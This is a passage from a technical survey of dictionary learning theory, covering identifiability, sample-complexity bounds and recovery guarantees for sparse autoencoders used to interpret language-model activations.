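This makes sense only if L is lowest at the true dictionary, A∗. A∗ is locally identifiable with respect to an objective if it is a local minimum of that objective, and globally identifiable if it is a global minimum. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) also describes a stricter version in which every local minimum is equivalent to A∗, so the starting point doesn't matter. These definitions all depend on the objective, whereas Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem concerns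 only the samples.

### A true dictionary that is not the best one

Wang and colleagues give an example in the plane where A∗ is locally but not globally identifiable. The atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is active with probability 0.67. When both are active, their coefficients have nearly equal magnitudes and random signs, so 45% of the samples lie close to one of the two diagonals. A rival dictionary with atoms along the diagonals represents each of these samples with one large and one small coefficient.

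With unlimited samples, L is 10.74 at the true dictionary and 10.59 at the rival, so a perfect minimiser would return a wrong dictionary. The true dictionary is still a local minimum, because rotating its atoms slightly gives every sample with one active atom a second, small coefficient, which always raises L. The changes in the other samples cancel on average.

This makes the minimum sharp, meaning that L rises at least in proportion to the distance from it, as |t| does at t = 0 and t² does not. Wang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples, no dictionary other than A∗ can be a sharp local minimum, up to relabelling and sign flips. A learner could therefore use sharpness to choose among its results. Their test for sharpness perturbs the inner products between atoms and checks whether the minimum stays in place. For example, |t| + 0.1t still has its minimum at zero, but t² + 0.1t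 does not. For a square dictionary, the test splits into n convex problems.

The theorem requires the non-zero coefficients to have a continuous distribution, which excludes coefficients that are always ±1. With two orthonormal atoms and non-zero coefficients of ±1, every sample with both atoms active lies on a diagonal. The diagonals are then a second sharp minimum, and it is the lower of the two if each atom is active with probability above 0.59.

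### How much overlap a square dictionary tolerates

A square, invertible dictionary gives each sample only one code, which makes the local condition easy to derive for two atoms. Let a and b have inner product c, and let each be active independently with probability q and a mean-zero coefficient. If the estimate of a tilts towards b by a small amount t, the coefficients change as follows:

- x_a becomes (1 + tc)x_a.
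- x_b becomes x_b − tx_a.

If b is active, the second change raises |x_b| as often as it lowers it. If b is inactive, it always adds |tx_a|. The average change in L is therefore

(tc + (1 − q)|t|) × E|x_a|,

which is positive for tilts in both directions exactly when |c| < 1 − q. Gribonval and Schnass had observed this rule in simulations with two atoms.

With more atoms, several can tilt towards b at once. Their savings add up, but the new coefficients they create at b have random signs and partly cancel, so tilting together is cheaper than tilting separately. Gribonval and Schnass guard against this by requiring the squared overlaps of each atom with all the others to sum to less than (1 − q)². Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of ℓ1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, calculate the trade-off exactly for Gaussian coefficients. If every pair of atoms overlaps by μ0 and every code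 has exactly k non-zero entries, A∗ is a local minimum when

√k μ0 < (n − k)/(n − 1),

and is not one when the inequality is reversed. The case of equality remains open, so the condition is only "almost" necessary. For any other square dictionary with coherence μ0, it is still sufficient.

The permitted k is therefore of order 1/μ0², compared with 1/μ0 for the classical guarantee. For 10,000 atoms in 10,000 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 0.01, the classical guarantee holds up to k = 50. The condition of Gribonval and Schnass allows only half an active atom per sample on average, because it includes overlaps with atoms that are absent from most samples. Wu and Yu's condition allows k up to about 3,800.

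Wu and Yu checked their result with ten atoms and 2,000 samples per trial. They started an alternating algorithm at the true dictionary and measured how far it moved away. The boundary between cases where the algorithm stayed and cases where it moved away agreed well with the theory.

None of this gives a learner a way to reach A∗. Wang and colleagues give a region in which L is never lower than at A∗, but it is small. For orthonormal atoms and very sparse codes, the square root of the total squared error must be below 0.088, or about 0.0009 per atom when n = 10,000. Even this region could contain other local minima.

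They also cover coefficients that are never negative, which most of the theory excludes. For atoms with a common overlap μ0 and coefficients equal to the absolute values of Gaussians, A∗ is a sharp local minimum if

(2k − n − 1)/(n − 1) < μ0 < 1.

For orthonormal atoms, this condition limits k to half the number of atoms, whereas random signs allow any k below n. For sparse codes, the condition is looser. With n = 10,000 and k = 20, it allows any positive overlap below 1, while the limit for random signs is 0.22. The two-atom calculation shows why. Tilting a away from b lowers the coefficient of a by tc, but now raises the coefficient of b whenever both are active. Thresholding does not benefit, since non-negative coefficients can still add up to large cross-talk.

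These local results hold with on the order of n log n samples, but the constant is large. For 100 orthonormal atoms, each active with probability 0.1, the explicit bound in Gribonval and Schnass requires about 2.5 million samples for 99% confidence, although n log n is only 460.

### Local minima with noise and more atoms than dimensions

Each sample has many possible codes in an overcomplete dictionary, and noise makes exact reconstruction undesirable. *Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) therefore analyses the minimum of the lasso objective with penalty strength λ, averaged over samples.

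Their paper is a substantial revision of *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning*. It shows that, with high probability, this objective has a local minimum near A∗, at a total distance of order λ. The minimum is generally not at A∗, even without noise, because the penalty shrinks the coefficients. The distance goes to zero as the noise and λ go to zero.

The sparsity condition requires the cumulative coherence, the largest sum of absolute overlaps between one atom and any k others, to be at most 1/4. Cumulative coherence never exceeds kμ0, so the condition holds for the spikes and Hadamard atoms up to k = 25. The supports are uniformly random, and the non-zero coefficients must be uncorrelated in several senses but need not be independent. The theorem still holds with a limited amount of outliers, which are samples that do not follow the sparse model.

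Gribonval and colleagues' theorem requires on the order of nm³ samples. Unlike many earlier sample counts, this number does not grow as the target accuracy becomes finer. As with square dictionaries, the theorem doesn't give an algorithm for reaching the minimum.

Wu and Yu conjecture that k of order 1/μ0² is also the right limit for overcomplete dictionaries. They point out that Schnass proved approximate local recovery at this sparsity for a different objective.

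### What the samples determine

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) asked in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* how many samples determine a square dictionary, regardless of the objective used to find it. Let the columns of Y be the samples and the columns of X their codes, so that Y = A∗X. Row i of X lists the coefficients of atom i across all samples. Since A∗ is invertible, the rows of Y span the same space as the rows of X, and the rows of the code matrix in any other factorisation must also lie in that space.

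If each atom is active with probability q, a row of X has about qp non-zero entries, where p is the number of samples. Two rows rarely have their non-zero entries in the same places, so a combination of them has nearly 2qp. The rows of X are therefore the sparsest vectors in the space they span. Spielman and colleagues prove that this holds with high probability once p is of order n log n, for any q between 1/n and some constant. This order is the best possible at q = 1/n, because with fewer samples some atoms would probably never appear.

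The theorem does not require the dictionary to be incoherent, and it allows codes in which a constant fraction of the entries are non-zero. The √n limits on alternating algorithms are therefore not caused by a lack of information in the samples, at least for square dictionaries.

### Why linear programs stop near √n

Finding the sparsest vector in a space is hard in general, so Spielman and colleagues minimise the sum of absolute values instead:

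minimise ‖wᵀY‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1.

The constraint prevents w from being zero, and r is one of the samples. The problem is equivalent to choosing weights z on the unknown rows of X that minimise ‖zᵀX‖₁ subject to bᵀz = 1, where b is the code of r. A weight on row i counts towards the constraint in proportion to b_i. The norm is usually smallest when all the weight is on the row with the largest b_i, and the program then returns that row.

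With coefficients of ±1, all active entries of b tie in magnitude. Spielman and colleagues break the tie by taking r to be the sum of two samples, so that an atom with the same sign in both has an entry of ±2. After solving the program for many choices of r, they keep the sparsest independent rows and compute the dictionary from them. The method recovers every row with high probability from order n² log² n samples if k is at most of order √n.

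For denser codes, a mixture of rows can give the program a lower objective than a single row. With n = 10,000, k = 400, coefficients of ±1, and a single sample as r, placing all the weight on one active row gives an objective of 0.04 per sample, because that atom is active in 4% of samples. Spreading the weight evenly over all 400 active rows, at 1/400 each, lowers the objective to about 0.008, because a typical sample contains about 16 of these atoms and their signs mostly cancel. Spielman and colleagues prove that the program fails with high probability once k exceeds a constant times √(n log n), and that a nearly identical result holds for sums of two samples.

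This limit applies to one relaxation. The rows of X are still the sparsest vectors in the space, and another method may find them.

In experiments, recovery took far fewer samples than the theorem requires. Spielman and colleagues used 5n log n samples, about 1,200 for n = 60, and varied k from 1 to 10. Their best variant recovered nearly every dictionary except at n = 10 with k of at least 6. Two standard alternating methods sometimes got stuck in local minima, even with the best of five random starts.

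### Replacing the plane with a sphere

Sun and colleagues exceed the √n limit by changing the constraint. They first transform the samples linearly to make the dictionary nearly orthogonal. They then minimise a smoothed version of the same sum of absolute values, but require the weight vector to have length one.

In the example with k = 400, the mixture that made the linear program fail has length 1/20. Scaling it by 20 to put it on the sphere raises its objective value from 0.008 to 0.16, well above the 0.04 for a single row. More generally, the objective value is proportional to q for a single row and to √q for an even mixture of all rows, so single rows still have the lower value even if a constant fraction of entries are non-zero.

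The drawback is that a sphere is not convex. Spielman and colleagues had mentioned an earlier proposal with a similar constraint and considered it difficult to solve. Sun and colleagues proved that the only local minima lie near the rows of X, up to sign, and that a method using second derivatives escapes from the other critical points. A final linear program removes the small error caused by smoothing.

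In *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning*, Liang and colleagues analyse an alternating algorithm that also handles such dense codes. But unlike the method of Sun and colleagues, it needs an orthogonal dictionary and a starting point close to the true dictionary.

### Denser codes in overcomplete dictionaries

When m > n, knowing the row space of Y is no longer enough, because it does not contain all m rows of X. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, use high moments instead. For orthonormal atoms with ±1 coefficients and q = 0.1, the average of ⟨u, y⟩⁴ is 0.1 if the unit vector u is an atom, but about 0.03 if u is spread over many atoms. The atoms are thus the directions in which such averages are unusually large.

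Maximising a high-degree polynomial is itself difficult. The sum-of-squares method treats each product of entries of u as a separate unknown and requires every squared polynomial to be non-negative. The resulting problem is convex, but its size grows quickly with the degree. When m is of order n, the method recovers each atom to any constant accuracy, even if k is a small constant fraction of m. In that case the running time is m raised to a power of order log m. If the constant in the exponent is one, this is about 10⁴³ operations for m = 20,000. The running time becomes polynomial if k is at most m^(1−c) for some fixed c > 0. Wang and colleagues note that non-negative coefficients do not satisfy the moment assumptions.

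*Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov and White, 2022) reaches nearly the same sparsity in polynomial time. Like pairwise reweighting, its method gives more weight to samples that correlate with a chosen one, but it uses the resulting covariance to estimate the whole subspace spanned by that sample's active atoms. Intersecting the subspaces of several samples isolates the atoms they share. With m = 20,000 and k = 1,000, two random supports share 50 atoms on average, three share 2.5 and four share 0.125, so a few intersections can isolate a single atom.

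For dictionaries with restricted isometry in sufficiently high dimensions, this works for k up to order n, apart from logarithmic factors. It recovers supports and signs exactly, so the learner can then estimate the dictionary as accurately as the number of samples permits.

The table compares these guarantees with those for alternating algorithms. The orders omit constants, and the entries for alternating algorithms also omit logarithmic factors in sample size and running time. The guarantees assume different models of the codes.

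| Method | Dictionary | Permitted k | Samples | Running time | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Square, invertible | √n | n² log² n | Polynomial; many linear programs | Dictionary and codes exactly, without a starting dictionary |
| Sun and colleagues | Square, invertible | Constant fraction of n | Polynomial | Polynomial | Dictionary and codes, from any start |
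| Liang and colleagues | Orthogonal | Constant fraction of n | n | n²p per step | Dictionary, from a close start |
| Arora and colleagues, sign rule | Incoherent, overcomplete | √n/(μ log n) | mk per step | mnp per step | Dictionary up to an error of order √(k/n), from a close start |
| Rambhatla and colleagues | Incoherent, overcomplete | √n/(μ log n) | mk² per step | mnp per step | Dictionary and codes to any accuracy, from a close start |
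| Barak and colleagues | Overcomplete, m of order n | Constant fraction of m | Polynomial if k ≤ m^(1−c) | m^O(log m) at the densest | Each atom to constant accuracy |
| Novikov and White | Overcomplete, restricted isometry | n, up to logarithmic factors | Polynomial | Polynomial | Signed supports exactly; dictionary to any accuracy |

The √n limit in the rows for Arora and Rambhatla comes from the proofs, and NOODL converged well above it in experiments. A computational limit would be a sparsity above which every fast algorithm fails even though the samples still determine the dictionary. None of these theorems establishes such a limit, and the results of Novikov and White rule out √n as one for dictionaries with restricted isometry.

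### How many samples any method needs

Without noise, counting equations gives a rough minimum. The p samples supply pn numbers, while the unknowns are m(n − 1) for the unit-norm atoms and pk for the codes. Even if the supports are known, the learner therefore needs about

p ≥ m(n − 1)/(n − k).

For n = 10,000, m = 20,000 and k = 20, this is just over 20,000 samples, or about one per atom. Even with their constants set to one, the theorems for NOODL and for the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues require at least 400 times as many samples, but experiments on both algorithms suggest that most of this gap comes from the proofs.

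With noise, the minimum depends on the accuracy. Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2016), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, prove lower bounds on the mean squared error that every learner must accept for its least favourable dictionary, however much computation it uses. A simpler argument shows how such limits arise. Suppose someone reveals all the codes. The remaining problem is ordinary linear regression, where no method has a smaller worst-case error than least squares. Each atom is active in about pk/m samples, and the noise in each sample has a squared length of nσ², so an error of δ per atom takes roughly

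p ≥ σ²mn/(kδ²).

A learner who must also find the codes cannot do better. For the same dictionary size, σ = 0.01 and an error of 0.045, the bound is about 500,000 samples. Halving the error quadruples the bound. The local-minimum theorem of Gribonval and colleagues requires on the order of nm³ samples, which would be about 8 × 10¹⁶ at these sizes if the constant were one.

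## Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is close to the threshold decoder of Arora and colleagues, which keeps the entries of Aᵀy whose magnitude reaches C/2. A standard SAE computes

x = ReLU(Wy + b),

where W is the encoder matrix, b is a vector of biases, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Researchers call the entries of x latents. If W = Aᵀ and every bias is −C/2, a latent is active when the inner product of its atom with the sample exceeds C/2. For codes with no negative entries, the encoder then finds the right support whenever thresholding finds the right signed support.

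The two methods differ in several other ways:

| Step | Alternating algorithm | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix used for decoding | Transpose of the current dictionary | Encoder matrix, often trained separately |
| Threshold | C/2 for every atom | One learned bias per latent |
| Signs of coefficients | Both | Positive only |
| Values above the threshold | Unchanged | ReLU reduces them by the threshold |
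| Number of active atoms | Varies | Varies, or fixed at K in a TopK SAE |
| Dictionary update | Codes held fixed | Encoder and decoder change together |

ReLU never outputs negative values, so an atom whose coefficient takes both signs needs two latents with opposite weights. Nonnegative codes need only one latent per atom, but they violate the zero-mean assumption, so cross-talk may add up instead of cancelling.

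ReLU also shrinks the coefficients. With C = 1, it turns coefficients of 1 and 3 into 0.5 and 2.5, even without cross-talk. Doubling the length of the decoder's column would restore the first coefficient to 1 but turn the second into 5. The JumpReLU variant avoids this shrinkage by leaving values above the threshold unchanged, which makes it a one-sided version of hard thresholding.

A TopK SAE keeps the K largest latents, so it needs no threshold but requires a fixed sparsity level. If each of 1,000 atoms is active independently with probability 1%, samples contain ten active atoms on average, but only about one sample in eight contains exactly ten. In the rest, a TopK encoder with K = 10 has to add false atoms or leave out true ones.

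The difference in training matters most for the theory because it breaks an assumption of the convergence proofs for alternating algorithms. These proofs assume that the algorithm computes each sample's code from the current dictionary. When the encoder and decoder have separate weights, the decoder's gradient gives the Olshausen–Field update, the residual times the latent's value, but the same training step changes the encoder using a different gradient. The encoder can then drift away from the decoder, a case the proofs do not cover.

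### The amortisation gap

An SAE learns one encoder and applies it to every sample, instead of searching for the best code for each sample. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2024 that an encoder made of a linear map and a fixed nonlinearity has this gap even when sparse recovery is possible.

The three atoms in the plane show why. Suppose every code has a single positive entry, between C and X in size. Picking the atom with the largest inner product with the sample gives the exact code. Let the SAE latent for a₂ have weights w, scaled so that ⟨w, a₂⟩ = 1. Since a₂ = a₁ + a₃, the inner products of w with a₁ and a₃ add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. A ReLU latent that returns coefficients of different sizes correctly must have zero bias, so it also responds to a₁ or a₃. JumpReLU can avoid this false response only if its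 threshold is above X/2 but no higher than C, which requires X < 2C. Training the encoder separately does not help, because the argument holds for any w. A TopK encoder with K = 1 and W = Aᵀ decodes all these samples correctly, because it compares the latents with one another.

However, TopK selection does not remove cross-talk from the values it keeps. Let B = WA∗, so that B_ij is the response of latent i to atom j. An ideal encoder would make B the identity matrix, but this is impossible because B has rank at most n < m. If every diagonal entry is 1, the argument behind the Welch bound shows that the off-diagonal entries have a mean square of at least (m − n)/(n(m − 1)). With n = 10,000, m = 20,000 and 100 active coefficients of ±1, the typical error before the nonlinearity is therefore at least 7%, whatever the encoder's weights. Using the atoms of a random dictionary as weights gives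 10%, so training the encoder's weights separately can reduce the error only a little. Iterative decoding with exact atoms removes this error if there is no noise.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares linear maps and sparse optimisation by the number of dimensions, n, that each needs. A single linear map needs n to be nearly quadratic in k to read back every combination of k active atoms, while sparse optimisation can succeed with n proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. Even a simple nonlinearity can help. If two sparse non-negative coefficients share one dimension as y = x₁ − x₂, every linear map leaves at least half of each coefficient's variance unexplained. With ReLU, the unexplained fraction goes to zero as the coefficients become sparser.

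Replacing the encoder with an iterative decoder can close the gap. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) credits O'Neill and colleagues and Costa and colleagues with encoders of this kind. O'Neill and colleagues reported more accurate codes with little extra computation. Each step of iterative hard thresholding takes about as much computation as one more pass through the encoder, since computing the residual involves only the active atoms.

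More accurate decoding does not necessarily lead to better atoms, as the experiments of Christie and colleagues with random starts showed.

### Recovery from samples with a single atom

Theorems on autoencoders and sparse coding predate the use of SAEs to interpret language models. In 2018, Rangamani and colleagues proved that, for samples from a sparse-coding model, the expected gradient of a ReLU autoencoder is almost zero near the true dictionary. Training that reached the dictionary would therefore barely move away from it, but training might never reach it. In 2019, Nguyen, Wong and Hegde proved that gradient descent recovers the dictionary from a suitable starting point when the encoder and decoder share their weights. Their result also covers non-negative codes.

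Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, instead ask which weights minimise the reconstruction loss. Their theorems make the following assumptions:

- Each atom is active independently with probability 1 − S, with a positive coefficient.
- The encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder matrix, with no biases and at least as many latents as atoms.
- No two atoms have a positive inner product.
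- The sparsity S approaches 1, so nearly all samples that are not zero contain a single atom.

Under these assumptions, the true dictionary minimises the loss. The proof groups samples by the number of active atoms. Samples with no active atoms cause no error, and samples with two or more become negligible as S approaches 1. When only atom u is active, latent u returns its coefficient exactly. The other inner products are zero or negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and the reconstruction is perfect. The theorem is stated as recovering arbitrary codes as well as atoms, but it recovers codes only for samples with one active atom.

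The condition on inner products means the theorem cannot apply when there are more than twice as many atoms as dimensions, because at most 2n directions in ℝⁿ can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative. Cui and colleagues used 200 features in 20 dimensions in their synthetic experiment, five times the limit. Even so, as S increased, fewer features activated each latent on average, which agrees with the theory.

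With more active atoms per sample, recovery can fail in two ways that Cui and colleagues call feature shrinking and feature vanishing. Their example of shrinking has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), which produce the sample (0.5, 0.2). The encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), which is sparser than the true code and produces exactly the same sample, so no method could determine from the sample alone which code was true.

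Their example of vanishing has three atoms 120 degrees apart and the code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0), which does not reconstruct the sample. A sparse decoder would find (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs it perfectly but is not the true code. The failure is therefore due partly to the encoder and partly to having three active atoms in two dimensions.

The paper also claims that the true dictionary minimises the loss at every sparsity level if overlapping atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons. This is correct for opposite pairs, where every sample is reconstructed exactly because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. It can fail for triangles. If the three coefficients are independent Gaussians with means so far above zero that they are almost never negative, making all the weights about 6% longer lowers the loss by about 6%. The proof shows only that the average residual is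 zero, which does not imply that the gradient is zero.

### Zero loss with the wrong atoms

According to another theorem in the same paper, the true dictionary is the only minimiser, up to reordering, when there are as many latents as atoms. The proof covers only the case of a 2 × 2 identity matrix, and the general claim is false.

The four atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) meet all the conditions. An SAE whose four latents are these atoms rotated by 45 degrees also reconstructs every sample perfectly, since each pair of opposite latents returns the sample's exact component along its line. Every latent is 45 degrees from the nearest true atom.

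The rotated solution uses two latents of 0.71 for a sample that the true dictionary represents with one latent of 1. A penalty on the sum of the latents, or TopK with K = 1, would therefore favour the true dictionary, but the theorem's loss includes neither.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse a larger family of models. Besides SAEs, it includes transcoders, which predict the output of a network component from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several sets of activations together. For an SAE with decoder matrix D, they approximate the loss by

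Σ_i M_i‖A∗_i − Dσ(WA∗_i)‖²,

where σ is the activation function and M_i is the probability that atom i appears alone times the mean square of its coefficient. The approximation again keeps only samples with a single atom. If k̄ is the average number of active atoms and E the largest possible squared reconstruction error, its error is at most k̄²E.

The theorem allows k̄ up to 1, but at k̄ = 1 the bound is E, which holds for any loss. The bound is informative only when k̄ is well below 1. The theorem also requires atoms to appear roughly independently, which the listed assumptions omit. If two atoms always appear together, neither ever appears alone, so neither contributes to the approximate loss.

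Tang and colleagues state that some solutions have zero loss without recovering any true feature, whereas Dorrell summarises the result as showing that only the true features minimise this loss. Tang and colleagues also plot an example with four features, in which the trained SAE's directions are rotated away from the true ones although its loss is close to zero. Their theorem on global minima shows that the loss is zero if and only if the SAE perfectly reconstructs each atom when it is presented alone. The rotated cross satisfies this condition, as does the true dictionary if its atoms do not interfere.

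Training can also stop before the loss reaches zero. Tang and colleagues show that if each latent keeps responding to the same set of atoms, the approximate loss is convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder and vice versa, much like the usual dictionary learning objective. They then construct points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. In their example, one latent responds equally to two orthonormal atoms and reconstructs each as (1/2, 1/2), while the other latent is dead, meaning it never activates.

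Whether such a point traps gradient descent depends on the activation function. With TopK and K = 1, as in the example, small changes to the dead latent have no effect because TopK always selects the other latent. With plain ReLU, tiny random weights on the dead latent may let it start reconstructing part of the residual. The theorem proves that these points are common, but not that training gets stuck at them.

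Tang and colleagues tested whether resetting dead latents helps by training SAEs with 131,072 latents on activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The run with resetting ended at a lower loss, but this does not show that the learned atoms are correct.

### Two remedies and their scores

Cui and colleagues propose multiplying each coordinate of the residual by a weight before computing the loss. If the SAE uses the true atoms and e = x∗ − x is the error in the code, the reconstruction loss is the average of ‖A∗e‖², whereas the goal in recovering the true code is to minimise ‖e‖². The weights are meant to bring these two losses closer together. Coordinates that mix many atoms get smaller weights, and since the mixing is unknown, they use the variance of each coordinate as a proxy.

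If an error e satisfies A∗e = 0, the weighted loss is zero for any choice of weights. In the shrinking example, e = (0, 0.8, 0.8) and the last two atoms are opposites, so A∗e = 0 and the weighted loss is still zero. In the synthetic experiment with 200 features, however, reweighting lowered the error in the codes when S was low, with similar reconstruction error.

They also tested the method on the language model Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs with K = 32. One language model described the samples that activated a latent most strongly, and another used the description to predict which other samples would activate it. Reweighting raised the accuracy of these predictions by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. This shows that the latents became easier to describe, but not that they recovered true atoms.

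Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards known atoms. They tested it on synthetic data with 1,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, each atom active 1% of the time, using autoencoders with 16,000 latents. They counted an atom as recovered if some encoder weight vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it, and they excluded the anchored atoms from the scores. BatchTopK selects the largest latents across a batch, so the number selected per sample can vary. Matryoshka SAEs train with several values of K at once.

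| Type of SAE | Atoms recovered | With anchoring | Mean best match | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.982 | 0.985 |

The choice of activation function matters far more than anchoring. The best match for an atom among 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15, so the ReLU SAE did only slightly better than chance. The score may understate the ReLU SAE's performance because it compares the true atoms with the encoder's weights rather than the decoder's columns, and the encoder's weights can deviate from an atom's direction to reduce cross-talk.

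The theorem on the approximate loss does not explain the high scores of the other three SAEs. The average sample in this benchmark contains ten atoms, so the bound on the approximation error is 100 times the largest possible squared error. As with NOODL, recovery works outside the range that the proof covers.

### Training with adapted biases

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves what it describes as the first recovery guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. The 2019 theorem is an earlier example, but it requires a suitable starting point, whereas the 2025 theorem covers training from random weights.

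They first ask whether the samples determine the atoms. Their conditions are:

- The number of active atoms per sample is at most a constant k, and all coefficients are non-negative.
- Each code has length one, and when an atom is active, its average coefficient is not too small.
- Among the samples that contain any given atom, the fraction that also contain any particular other atom is much smaller than 1/√m.
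- The coherence of the dictionary goes to zero as the problem grows.

The number of atoms can be unknown and larger than n. The theorem shows that any other decomposition satisfying these conditions contains either nearly the same atoms or, for each true atom, a group of atoms whose non-negative combination points in nearly the same direction. The proof constructs a linear map that almost inverts the matrix of codes, then applies it to the samples to recover the atoms. In practice, the conditions seem to exclude splitting an atom into a group, because the parts would either be nearly parallel or appear together too often.

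For the theorem on training, Chen and colleagues also assume that the entries of the atoms are independent Gaussians. The encoder and decoder share weights, and a smooth function replaces ReLU. Every latent has the same fixed negative bias b, chosen so that a random latent is active on a small fraction f of the samples.

They also make the SAE's output vanishingly small, so the residual is the sample itself. Each latent then learns independently of the others. At every step it sums all the samples, weighted by how strongly they activate it, and rescales the result to unit length. This resembles Iterative Atom Refinement, which repeatedly averages the samples with the largest inner products.

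The proof has four main steps:

1. Start with M random latents, so many that each atom has one that is unusually well aligned with it and only weakly aligned with the others.
2. Show that the inputs to the activation function remain nearly Gaussian during training. A few updates depend on only a few projections of the random atoms, and the rest is still as random as before.
3. Separate each update into a contribution from the target atom and noise from the others, and bound the noise.
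4. Show that the alignment α, the cosine between the latent and its atom, grows quickly towards 1.

The first step explains why the theorem needs such a wide SAE. If the atoms have length √n, their inner products with a random unit vector are roughly standard Gaussian. With M/m latents per atom, the best inner product is about √(2 log(M/m)). For the latent to respond to its atom, this number times the atom's coefficient h must exceed |b|, which gives

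M ≥ m exp(b²/(2h²)).

If all k active coefficients are equal, h² = 1/k, so the required width grows exponentially with k. For m = 384, k = 3 and f = 0.01, this condition alone requires about 1.3 million latents.

In the last step, if we ignore noise and logarithmic factors, the recursion is

1/α_next ≤ 1 + (f/(ρn)) × 1/α,

where ρ is the fraction of samples that contain the most common atom. With n = 100 and the same values of m, k and f, the factor f/(ρn) is about 0.013. A latent with an alignment of 0.1 would therefore reach 0.88 in a single step.

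The theorem shows that after a constant number of steps, every atom has a latent whose cosine similarity with it approaches 1 as the problem grows. It does not cover the codes or the remaining latents. With 1.3 million latents for 384 atoms, a learner would still have to identify which latents match atoms.

The fraction f must be well above 1/m, so that latents are active often enough to learn, but well below both n/m and another limit that depends on how much the coefficients vary. For codes with three equal coefficients, that limit is m^(−2/3).

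Experiments by Chen and colleagues support these predictions about f. With 65,536 atoms and about 262,000 latents, the range of f that gave good recovery widened as n increased. In another experiment, with 256 atoms in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply once the fraction of samples shared by two atoms approached 1/√m, or about 6%.

The experiments needed far fewer latents than the theorem requires, for example 1,024 for 384 atoms. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the interaction between latents that their proof removes. In an ordinary SAE, once a latent has learned an atom, the reconstruction subtracts that atom from the residual, so other latents are less likely to learn it too.

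The practical algorithm also adjusts the biases during training instead of keeping them fixed. It lowers a latent's bias if the latent is active more often than its target and raises the bias if the latent is almost never active. This sets the threshold from the data and doesn't require knowing C.

A single target works poorly when some atoms are much rarer than others. In experiments where half the atoms were rarer than the rest, recovery fell substantially once the rare atoms appeared less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. Dividing the latents into groups, each with half the previous group's target, still recovered many of the rare atoms even when they appeared less than a tenth as often as the common ones. Grouping gave no clear advantage when the weaker atoms had smaller coefficients instead of appearing less often.

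## Whether language-model activations meet the assumptions

To treat an SAE's atoms as the features of a language model, one needs an argument with four premises:

1. Each activation vector is a sum of a few directions, and the directions are the same for every input.
2. The directions are incoherent.
3. Their coefficients are nearly independent.
4. Training finds the true directions whenever the other premises make them recoverable.

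Nobody can check these assumptions directly, because the true directions in a language model are unknown. The evidence comes from trained SAEs and from artificial data with known directions.

### Sparse sums of fixed directions

SAEs reconstruct much of an activation vector from a few latents, and Dorrell notes that researchers have used the learned directions to control what models write. Both results fit the sparsity premise, but they also fit other explanations. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Readable latents are no better as evidence, because SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models also yield plausible explanations, according to a finding cited in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026).

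Some latents in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 are not sparse. They are active on 10% to 50% of samples, compared with 0.4% for the average atom in a dictionary of 16,384 with 64 active per sample. These dense latents come in pairs with opposite atoms, and the pairs disappear if latents may take negative values. Dorrell shows that the training objective explains this. When the data lie along a single line and the sparsity penalty is small, the best SAE uses one latent if the variable is at its minimum in more than half of the samples, and two opposite latents otherwise. Such a pair therefore probably encodes one variable that is rarely zero.

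Sparsity may also depend on what the network does. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count a layer's effective features as

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i),

where p_i is the share of the total activation that belongs to latent i. Five latents with equal shares give F = 5. In toy models with known features, this measure correlates strongly with the truth (r = 0.94). In the small language model Pythia-70M, the number of effective features per neuron peaks in the early layers. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks it does not exceed one, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to inputs that are not sparse. The count depends on the SAE, however. If training splits one feature into ten latents that are active on different inputs, F counts them as ten.

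### How much the directions overlap

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studies a toy network that has to store m = 10,000 equally common, independent features in fewer dimensions. With k features active on average, the network represents all m features only if its width is at least of order k log(m/k), which is about 265 for k = 50, apart from a constant factor. Narrower networks drop some features entirely, and no SAE can recover those. Above the critical width, the theory that best fits the trained networks assumes that the mean squared overlap between feature directions is the smallest the Welch bound allows. Training can therefore produce nearly incoherent directions, at least on average and for independent features.

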